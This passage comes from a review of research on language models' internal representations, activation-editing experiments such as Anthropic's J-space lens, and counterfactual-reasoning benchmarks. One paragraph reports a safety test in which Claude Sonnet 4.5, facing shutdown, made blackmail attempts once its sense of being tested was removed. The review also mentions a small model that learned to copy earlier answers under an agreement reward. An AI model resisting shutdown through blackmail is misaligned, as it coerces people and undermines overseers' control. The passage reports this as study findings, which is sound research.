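Even a well-controlled probe can identify information that plays no part in producing the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrated this with small ten-layer transformers that they trained to find a single digit of a number after converting it to another base. For a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero on the right, the answer is

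⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 83 in base 8 is 123. The middle digit is 2 because 83 divided by 8 rounds down to 10, and 10 divided by 8 leaves a remainder of 2.

The trained networks answered 99.8% of new problems correctly. At the place in the prompt that specifies D, probes recovered B^D perfectly (an R² of 1) and the quotient N / B^D almost perfectly (0.96). Predictions from the three input numbers alone reached only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotient. The networks therefore seemed to divide in stages, much as a person would.

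The comparison with untrained networks weakened this interpretation, since probes could recover some of the intermediate values nearly as well from random weights. Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions received from the place where the quotient was decodable by replacing that signal with the one from a different problem. If the signal carried the quotient, taking it from a problem with a different N should have changed the answer. The answer never changed when the other problem had a different N or a different base, but when it had a different D, the network gave that problem's answer 99.8% of the time.

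The answer positions therefore used the information about which digit to find, but not the quotient stored in the same place. The networks may still do something like division later, in the answer positions, which the researchers did not fully analyse, and these were tiny networks with one task. But the probes passed the test against the input alone and still suggested the wrong account of how the networks produced the answer, so passing that test cannot establish that a model uses what a probe finds.

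### An audit of vectors that replace written reasoning

Some researchers want models to reason with vectors instead of written steps. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, list four properties that such a vector needs if it is to do the job of the text it replaces:

- *Causality.* Replacing the written reasoning with the vector leaves the model's predictions about the following text unchanged.
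- *Minimality.* The vector keeps what the answer requires and discards the rest of the question.
- *Separability.* Answers with different meanings have distinguishable vectors.
- *Stability.* Different wordings of an answer share a vector, and the vector for a question preserves how uncertain its answer is.

Seddik and Fard tested three training-free methods on five open models, and every method failed on all four properties. The vectors contained information about the question but little of the reasoning they were supposed to replace. Methods that train a model to use the vectors did better. Two of the three they tested, on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, met every property except minimality.

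The failures in this audit are weaker evidence about language models in general than they might seem. In the untrained methods, the models unsurprisingly failed to reason with the vectors, since they had never learned to. One result does concern ordinary activations. The activation at the end of a question was no better than a numerical summary of the question's text at distinguishing the upcoming answers or showing whether they would vary. A study that decodes something about a model's upcoming answer should therefore check whether it can be predicted from the question alone.

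### What decoding can establish

Decoding can establish only the first step on the scale for counterfactual richness. Success on new kinds of sentences makes it more likely that a probe has found the intended property, but not that the model uses that property.

The largest model in these studies had 72 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 15 billion, while Brown University estimates that today's models have more than a trillion. Extrapolating across that gap is hard because the effects of size were mixed. Plausibility vectors were more reliable in larger models, but Lampinen and colleagues found that the flips during conversations were more dramatic in larger versions of Gemma, and Haller and colleagues saw signs that truth representations become more fragile with scale. The plausibility result probably holds for frontier models, since it already appears at two billion parameters.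 It is unknown whether frontier models' truth representations are steadier than those of the smaller models.

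## Changing internal states to see what they do

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's answer, so researchers who want to know what a state does have to change it. They run the model on a prompt, replace one internal state with another, leave the rest of the computation alone and look at the output. Almost any large edit will change what a model writes, so they also need to work out beforehand what the output should be if the state means what they think it means. An edit is informative when the model gives the answer that would be correct if the new content were true, as when the teleported taxi turned toward its destination from its new location.

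### A capital and a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The researchers broke the activations down into features and traced how these influenced one another. They found one path from Dallas to Austin that passed through features for Texas, and another that was more direct.

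Researchers tested the two-step route by suppressing the Texas features and adding California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia features instead, it answered "Atlanta". The answer would have stayed "Austin" if the Texas features had no influence, and an edit that merely disrupted the model would have been unlikely to produce the correct capital of another state.

The researchers also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The model was therefore using the planned word to construct the line. The plan is also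 a clear case of decoupling, because it concerned a word that was not yet in the text.

The method needed a lot of manual work, and the researchers reported that their circuit diagrams gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Texas experiment also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that features for California make "Sacramento" more likely whatever the question is. To test this, researchers have to make the same edit while asking different questions.

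### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this on a much larger scale. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for a few. They looked for states that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to.

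Their method measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the stream at the end of the network, from which the model computes its output. For layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t).

Here h_ℓ(t) is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a grid of numbers that gives the change in each entry of the final stream for a tiny change in each entry of the earlier one. The average covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. To read an activation h, the researchers then calculated

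lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Multiplying by J_ℓ translates the activation into the form its content typically takes at the end of the network, and "norm" rescales the result. W_U is the model's table for converting the final stream into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into numbers that add to one. The highest-ranked tokens are the words the activation most disposes the model to produce, now or later in the text.

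The averaging matters because a state can promote different words in different contexts. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score for "France" by 2, 1 and 3 points in three passages. It also raises the score for "Paris" by 3 points in the first passage, which contains a question about a capital, but not at all in the other two. The averages are 2 for "France" and 1 for "Paris", so the lens associates the direction mainly with France. If the lens used only the first passage, it would associate the direction mainly with Paris.

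Every token has its own direction at each layer, called a lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough lens vectors could reconstruct any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the activations that can result from adding positive amounts of a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25. For any activation, they find the closest point in the J-space and treat the difference as lying outside it. The part inside never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. It carries meaningful content only in layers from about a third of the way through the network to shortly before the output.

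### Swapping an unspoken step

When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace the spider with an ant, the researchers measured the amounts s and a of the two lens vectors in the activation and exchanged them:

h′ = h + (s − a)(v_ant − v_spider).

If the activation contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", the edit removes four units of "spider" and adds four of "ant". The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8".

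The researchers repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for an edit to two directions out of thousands, but the method failed in 30% of cases even on the larger models.

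The vector for "spider" might also contain a little of the vector for "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly, without a second step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the animal swap with a direct swap of the answers. If both edits worked in the same way, they should take effect at the same depth. The animal swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

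They also built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept through different clues. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 cases, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in only 6% of cases. A probe would find the concept in either part, but the model's reasoning depends almost entirely on the J-space part.

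Arithmetic gives an even sharper test, because the same number should have different consequences at different stages. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the model favoured 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, rose sharply. The effect of 63 depended on which intermediate result it replaced, so it wasn't just a nudge toward a particular answer. The lens also showed the concept "doubled", and changing it to "tripled" made the model answer 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But replacing the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model apparently performs the first addition outside the J-space.

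### One state and many questions

The experiment most relevant to counterfactual richness applies one edit to several questions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and replaced "France" with "China" inside the model the same way each time. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that the currency became the yuan. It argues that at most one of these answers could have changed if each type of question used its own stored version of the country.

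This rules out the simpler explanation of the Texas result, since a state that only promoted "Beijing" would not also produce "yuan". It also distinguishes the model from a lookup table, where "capital of France" and "language of France" are separate entries and changing one does not affect the other, and from the spam filter, whose state for a suspicious link is of no use in any other task. If many processes can read one state, a model that infers from a few clues that a story takes place in China can immediately use all its stored information about China. What-if inference needs the same arrangement, because supposing that the story takes place in China requires using that supposition in place of a fact and working out what follows.

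The full results are weaker than the example. The researchers tried four questions on each of four kinds of subject, with 12 swaps per question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 produced the right new answer, or 101 with an edit twice as strong. At the original strength, the edit worked in 42 of 48 swaps for countries, but in only 34 of 144 for months, animals and numbers together, and it never worked for numbers. Failures were most common when the original concept was barely visible through the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens does not find.

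The results therefore firmly establish step 2 on the richness scale, that the model uses the information, for several capable models released in late 2025. They also establish part of step 3, because the same state works in different combinations. But the combinations were all familiar, since the training data certainly covered the capital of China, and the researchers, not the model, introduced the supposition.

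A related experiment tested whether a model can keep a supposition separate from its actual input. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same with verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, using 24 examples of each. The name of the imagined property became much stronger in the J-space. A probe for that property, with its J-space component removed, hardly moved, although real examples of the property moved it by three to six standard deviations. The model could therefore represent "Python" without processing the code as Python. The researchers didn't ask it to draw conclusions from the supposition, so the experiment shows that the model has a place for hypothetical content, but not that it reasons well with it.

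### What a model can do without the J-space

If the J-space holds the states a model reasons with, removing it should harm reasoning more than other abilities. At every position, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors. They kept the components for tokens the model was already likely to produce next, because deleting those might only have stopped the model from giving its answer. They tested three strengths of deletion, each affecting a different range of layers.

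After the edit, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and the damage at most positions in ordinary text was much smaller than on multi-step questions. Even at the heaviest setting, the edit had essentially no effect on multiple-choice exams, finding answers in a passage, or judging sentiment or grammar. The same setting reduced accuracy on multi-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5's summaries, analogies, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

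Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, but the evidence is mixed. The model could still recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice exam, but its score on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, also dropped below Haiku's. On school mathematics problems, the edit did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think this is because the written steps record what the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

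A more precise experiment used passages in Spanish. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a question about the passage. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, "Spanish" was equally visible through the lens in all these tasks, but only some of them depended on it.

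Line lengths gave a similar result. A model that continues a text with regular line breaks has to keep track of how long each line is, but no numbers appeared in the J-space as it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore seems to have information in one form that serves a particular routine and in another that it can use for whatever the prompt requires. Only the second form is rich in Stafiniak's sense, so how rich a model's representation of line length is depends on what the model is doing.

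Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks the model can still do as "automatic", and suggest that the word could be defined as not needing the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need it, and without such predictions the division into automatic and flexible tasks only describes the results.

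Removing concepts can also affect longer behaviour. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The lens shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which is accurate because the scenario is invented. When the researchers deleted these and similar concepts, the share of responses in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model's correct assessment of its situation was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though it still refused on ethical grounds in most runs after the concepts were deleted.

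### The limits that the researchers acknowledge

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and many important ideas have no short name. The researchers also tried an experimental extension that covers longer words. When they used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's internal state during a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model's answer changed from Russian to German. But this version often shows the final answer instead of the steps that lead to it.

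A more serious gap for counterfactual richness is that the lens produces an unordered list of concepts. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom, and reasoning about an unreal situation requires keeping track of such relations. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well organise its concepts in ways the lens does not detect. They also don't know how concepts enter the J-space, and sometimes the lens's top words make no sense to them.

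### Responses from outside Anthropic

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's many specialised processes work unconsciously and share selected information through a central workspace of limited capacity. According to the theory, information becomes conscious by entering this workspace. Anthropic invited several outside researchers to respond and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain-based version of the theory, also released their response separately.

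*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) calls the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, then lists what was missing. One missing feature was the way information enters the brain's workspace, either suddenly and completely or not at all. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 active concepts compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind. Anthropic's team ran new experiments in response, and the two neuroscientists discuss the results in their final text. Dehaene acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the first draft.

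To test for sudden entry, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the start of the J-space's band of layers, they were close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This makes the state easier to reason with, but it may make it less accuracy-responsive if later layers lose the information that the evidence was balanced.

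To measure capacity, the team gave the model lists of unrelated words. Only about six of the words it had read were visible at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. The figure of 25 is much higher because many of the active vectors are variations on one idea. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results suggest limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of people.

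Another test adapts a method that psychologists use to study conscious control. The researchers gave the model a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they deleted "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name the country, but it became about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Deleting another country had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that lens vectors do more than make the model likely to say a word, because here the model needed the "France" vector to avoid saying "France".

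Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether the J-space registers confidence and errors, which is directly relevant to accuracy-responsiveness. The closest result so far comes from telling the model not to think about something while it copies a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway, and in 82% of trials so did the word "damn", compared with 30% in the same model before its training as an assistant. Neither model showed "damn" when told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a trace of self-monitoring. They have not shown that the failure causes the word to appear, since the instruction alone might do so. The model also did not correct anything as a result.

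Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims. The weakest is that the model has a set of states it can use flexibly. The second is that these states form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace, which broadcasts to specialised modules. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim and incomplete for the second. They remain very uncertain whether the models have any subjective experience.

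One reason Butlin and colleagues give is that the lens selects directions with a large average effect on the model's output, so it is less surprising than it seems that these directions are widely influential. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of a shared mechanism. They identified the 1% of attention components that best relayed lens vectors between positions and switched them off. The model then reported concepts the researchers had injected 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off random components did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues still find the evidence inconclusive because the selected components might relay only parts of the J-space.

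It matters for counterfactual richness whether a model's accessible states form a unified stream or a loose set, though richness doesn't require a workspace like the brain's. Butlin and colleagues imagine a model in which one group of accessible states serves arithmetic and another serves creative writing, with little contact between them. Such a model could reuse each state for several purposes and still be unable to combine states from the two groups freely, for example to work out the finances of a fictional kingdom. The swap experiments mostly stayed within one subject at a time, so they can't rule out this kind of separation.

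Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results. He and his collaborators replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda also considers a rival explanation of how models answer two-step questions. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city" and arrive at Paris without identifying France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. They did not in Claude, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely. But the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, so the two-step account may not hold for every question or every model.

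### What edits can get wrong

An edit can put a model into a state that it would never enter by itself. In the France experiment, the prompt still contained the word "France" while the researchers kept "China" in place at every position and through many layers, a combination that no ordinary text produces. A correct answer about China shows what the later layers can do with that state, which may differ from what they do in normal use. Doubling the strength of the edits raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, but it also moved the activations further from anything the model normally produces. Nanda adds that errors in the lens matter more for editing than for reading, because an imprecise vector adds its errors to the computation along with the intended concept.

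Researchers can reduce the problem by copying a state from a real run on another prompt, as in an interchange intervention, although its combination with the other activations may still be unnatural. They can also make an unrelated edit of the same size, as Gurnee and colleagues did in several experiments, to see how much of the effect is general disruption. The arithmetic results are also hard to explain as disruption, because damage to a network would be unlikely to produce 133 in one case and 70 in another.

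An edit can also produce the intended answer indirectly. Swapping the large part of a concept outside the J-space changed 28% of answers, but a further experiment reduced the figure to 6%, showing that the edit worked mostly by altering the J-space. Without that experiment, the model would have seemed to reason directly with the part outside the J-space. Few studies check for such indirect effects. A failed edit, meanwhile, is weak evidence that a model does not use a state. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both a direct and an indirect path from Dallas to Austin, and deleting one path in such a model may leave the answer unchanged because the other is sufficient.

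Most of these experiments also test only a single word or short answer that the model gives without written reasoning. Current frontier models usually write out their reasoning before answering difficult questions, and the result on mathematics problems suggests that they then depend less on holding intermediate steps internally. Editing activations reveals less about that kind of reasoning, because some of the states that guide it are sentences the model has already written.

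Such edits also require access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude. Anthropic has released its code, so anyone can try the method on open models, but the replication on Qwen used a model far smaller than the leading systems. By late 2026, newer models had overtaken all the versions of Claude that Gurnee and colleagues tested. Similar results for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and an unrelated open model make it likely that the newest systems also have reusable internal states, but nobody has published comparable swap rates for them.

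## Tests of reasoning from premises contrary to fact

In the swap experiments on Claude, the researchers supplied the supposition by replacing "France" with "China" inside the model. A simpler way to test what-if reasoning is to state the supposition in the prompt and score the answer. Anyone can do this with a closed model, so behavioural tests cover more frontier models than interpretability does. They can also test whether a model sets a learned fact aside without help, which is step 4 on the scale for counterfactual richness. Their weakness is that a wrong answer can have several causes.

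### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl answers counterfactual questions in three steps. In the earlier example, a seedling received one litre of water and grew 5 cm. Its growth follows the rule Y = 2X + noise, where X is the water, Y is the growth and the noise is the soil's contribution. The counterfactual question is how much it would have grown with four litres.

1. *Abduction.* Infer the hidden conditions from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + noise, the noise was 3.
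2. *Intervention.* Set X to 4 and leave the noise alone.
3. *Prediction.* Calculate the result, which is 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

A merely hypothetical question, such as how much a new seedling will grow with four litres, does not require abduction. The best answer is 9 cm, because the soil contributes 1 cm on average. A model that also answers 9 cm for the original seedling has not used what that seedling's growth showed about its soil.

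*CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) illustrates a related contrast with a pair of sentences that philosophers have discussed since at least 1970. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived" keeps the background fixed, including the fact that nobody else was shooting, and changes whether Kennedy died. "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" keeps his death fixed and changes the background so that there was another shooter. English marks the difference mainly through verb forms, so it is easy to answer the wrong question.

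A model could get this pair right just by recalling what philosophers have written about it. The same is true of popular what-ifs, such as how Europe would look if Germany had won the Second World War. A test of reasoning therefore needs numbers or stories that the model has not seen together with their answers.

Many tests that researchers call counterfactual also leave out abduction. "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" contains no hidden condition to infer. It is difficult because the model must override one learned fact while still using another. A model could be good at this and bad at abduction, or the reverse.

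### Small networks that learn all three steps

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on problems of the form Y = βX + noise. Each prompt contained a series of X and Y pairs with the same multiplier, β, but different noise. The prompt then identified one of the pairs and gave a new value of X, and the network had to predict Y. β changed from prompt to prompt, so the network had to infer it from the pairs, and the numbers were random, so it could not recall the answer.

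With enough pairs in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer came close to the best possible accuracy. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, also learned the task but needed more pairs. More varied training data reduced the transformers' errors, even on prompts generated differently from the training prompts. The transformers also beat a constant guess when the relation between X and Y was curved or the noise multiplied the result instead of adding to it.

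Miller and colleagues trace the ability to attention. Networks with attention but no MLPs learned the task, while networks with only MLPs did no better than always guessing the average. The MLP result is expected, because an MLP works on one position at a time and so never receives the earlier pairs. Among networks with eight attention heads in total (attention components that work in parallel), those with the heads spread over more layers made smaller errors. This suggests that the networks build up the answer in stages, but it does not identify any particular head that infers the noise.

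The network may have no state that represents the noise. It could also solve the worked example by computing 5 + 2 × (4 − 1), which gives 11 without calculating the noise value of 3. Miller and colleagues prove that a broad class of counterfactual problems reduces to this kind of calculation on observed values. Editing the activations could show which method a network uses. If one state represents the noise and researchers change it from 3 to 6, the answer should become 14. If the network uses the shortcut, researchers will find no such state to change.

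In a preliminary experiment, each prompt contained one history of a predator population and its prey, with random shocks to both. The networks then had to work out how the populations would have changed from different starting numbers under the same shocks. A recurrent network made the smallest errors, though the differences between designs were slight.

Each of these networks performed only one task. They show that a transformer can learn to answer true counterfactual questions, but not whether a model trained on text has learned to do so.

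### Premises that contradict learned facts

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on familiar tasks with one rule changed. In base-nine arithmetic, for example, 7 + 5 is 13, because the 1 stands for nine instead of ten. A model that can apply place value in any base will adapt, while one that has memorised sums will answer 12. The models managed some of the altered tasks but did consistently worse on them than on the usual versions. Those models are long obsolete, but later researchers have kept the design.

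Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, told GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) to assume a causal link, then asked whether one event causes another. When the assumed link agreed with what the models had learned, they were right at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, such as heavy rain making a boy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what they had learned, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the rate expected from guessing. An irrelevant assumption hardly affected GPT-5.

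The questions were hard to interpret, so what looks like a clear failure at step 4 may not be one. In one question, the model had to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand and then decide whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. Larger deserts might mean more cacti, but heavy rain is still bad for a cactus, and the prompt did not specify which real facts to keep. The standard prompt also included the sentence "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context." Yamin and colleagues used a language model to generate the events, so some of the official answers may be debatable.

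In a second experiment, they avoided this ambiguity by training small transformers on invented facts. The transformers learned to combine two facts, as one would to work out the Eiffel Tower's country from its city. The researchers then trained them further on questions that began with a false premise. The transformers first learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, and later learned to combine some premises with stored facts. But they never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant, even though these made up a third of the extra training.

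When Yamin and colleagues mixed the what-if questions into the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% on every type. So a transformer can learn when to override a stored fact, but whether it does depends on its training. The training text of frontier models contains many suppositions, such as those in novels and proofs by contradiction, so these models may be more like the networks that succeeded.

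Step 4 also requires that the learned fact remain available for later use. A prompt cannot erase a fact from a model's weights, but a supposition might affect later answers in the same conversation. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a check for this called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes a premise and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, a baker who sells 20 loaves at $3 each takes in $60. At $4 each, the total would be $80. Once the model restores the original price, it should answer $60 again.

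Lin and colleagues tested six small open models. On school mathematics problems, most of the models gave correct answers more often than consistent ones, which the researchers see as a sign that the models had memorised the problems. On questions about what short computer programs do, the reverse was generally true. In the transcripts the researchers discuss, inconsistency often arose because the model had failed to undo its own change, so the third question differed from the original.

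Consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first answer is still in the text when the model gives the third, so the model could copy it. One small model began to do something like this after an unusually long training run that rewarded agreement. Agreement between the first and third answers also doesn't show that the second is right.

### Rewriting a story

The CoBe benchmark comes closer to Pearl's full definition. It contains 2,377 scenarios, averaging 38 words each, in fields from medicine to entertainment. Each comes with three wordings of a request to rewrite it as it would have been if one thing had been different. To pass, a rewrite must change the consequences of the altered event and leave everything else alone, including background conditions that the text only implies. Connecting words must also fit, so "because of the storm" may need to become "despite the storm".

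The paper is undated but tests models that were current in late April 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%, for an average of 53.94%. A much smaller open model, Gemma-27B, reached 48.5%. Newer models have since replaced all three frontier systems, so the scores do not describe the current frontier.

Some of the failures clearly involve faulty causal reasoning. In one scenario, a professor has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that he would have seen the comet, treating a coincidence as a cause.

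Other errors look more like answers to a different question. One scenario describes steel that fractured because it contained too much carbon, and asks for a rewrite in which the steel had not fractured. Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the carbon content. The benchmark marks this as wrong because, on Pearl's definition, the carbon came first and must stay the same, so the steel has to survive despite it. Philosophers call reasoning from a changed effect to a changed cause "backtracking". People often reason this way, and someone who hears that the steel held would naturally suppose that it was better steel.

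Raghavan and colleagues argue that misreading cannot explain the low scores, because the three wordings of each request produced almost the same results. But none of the wordings tells the model to keep earlier events as they were, so a model could misread all three in the same way. The researchers deliberately left such instructions out to test how models respond to ordinary requests. That is a reasonable aim, but the results don't show whether the models could have followed Pearl's rules if the requests had stated them.

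The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also stricter than human experts. Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 answers with the majority view of three experts, and the published error rates imply that the experts accepted 67 and the judge only 48. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the judge's better knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and partly to its stricter view of grammar. The experts were unanimous on only 65 answers, which suggests that many had no obvious verdict. Nobody tested people on the rewriting task, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 54%.

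### Finding the stage that fails

In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided counterfactual reasoning into stages to find out where models go wrong. In one example, a student from a low-income family had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. A model has to identify the relevant factors, work out which affects which, recognise that the question changes whether the student had tutoring, and then infer the new study time and exam score. At each stage, the researchers gave the model the correct results of the earlier stages, so its mistakes on those stages could not lower its scores on later ones.

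One study tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 11 collections of problems involving text, images, mathematics and code. It measured performance by F1 score, which falls when an answer omits correct items or adds wrong ones. When given the factors in a problem, the models mostly scored above 90 out of 100 at identifying which ones affect which others. Inferring the outcome was harder, with GPT-5 scoring between 69 and 88 across the collections, Gemini 2.5 Pro between 47 and 75, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout between 39 and 64.

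Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble reasoning along a causal chain even when given the chain. The models do build chains better than they reason along them, but by less than the difference in scores. Building the chain was easy partly because the problems share a template, as the researchers acknowledge. Some answers marked wrong were also defensible. In one problem, a runner collapses during a marathon, and "overexertion" counted as an error because the expected explanation was dehydration.

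The study also leaves out abduction. In the tutoring example, the formula calculates the new score from the tutoring and the family's income, and doesn't use the five hours of study or the actual score of 78. Under Pearl's method, such a high score after so little study would be evidence of talent, and the student would have the same talent in the imagined case. The results therefore measure how well models predict the effects of an intervention, but not how well they learn from what actually happened.

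### Pulleys that do not pull

To answer a what-if question about a machine, a system needs some representation of how the machine's parts work together. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested for this with pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people picture mechanisms. They gave models the code for drawing a pulley system and asked for its mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The correct answers ranged from 1 to 5.

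GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave the exact mechanical advantage only 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five values. But their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. They seem to have been counting pulleys, a sensible rule of thumb because more pulleys usually mean a greater advantage. The rule fails when some pulleys only redirect the rope.

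The researchers then paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts and asked the models which had the greater mechanical advantage. The models chose the working system 80.7% of the time, but their explanations were often false. In one case, GPT-4 chose correctly but said that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

In the last experiment, the ropes and pulleys in both systems looked properly connected, but in one, pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 50.8%, no better than chance. Their accuracy on a pair also did not carry over when the researchers swapped left and right, so they had probably not worked out even a few of the systems. The prompts never mentioned that a system might not work, which may have misled the models, but they had rejected the jumbled systems despite the same omission.

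The pattern suggests that these models represented which parts a system had and roughly whether they were in order, but not how force passed through them. That would be a poor basis for reasoning about hypothetical changes, because a small change in the arrangement can alter what the whole machine does. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and Robertson and Wolff acknowledge that they did not test whether the result holds for other machines.

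### People make many of the same mistakes

Researchers often take such errors as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people do any better. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday problems with two possible answers. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the possible answers are that the soup gets warmer or colder. Most problems are about what happens next or what caused an event, so they test ordinary causal inference rather than full counterfactual reasoning.

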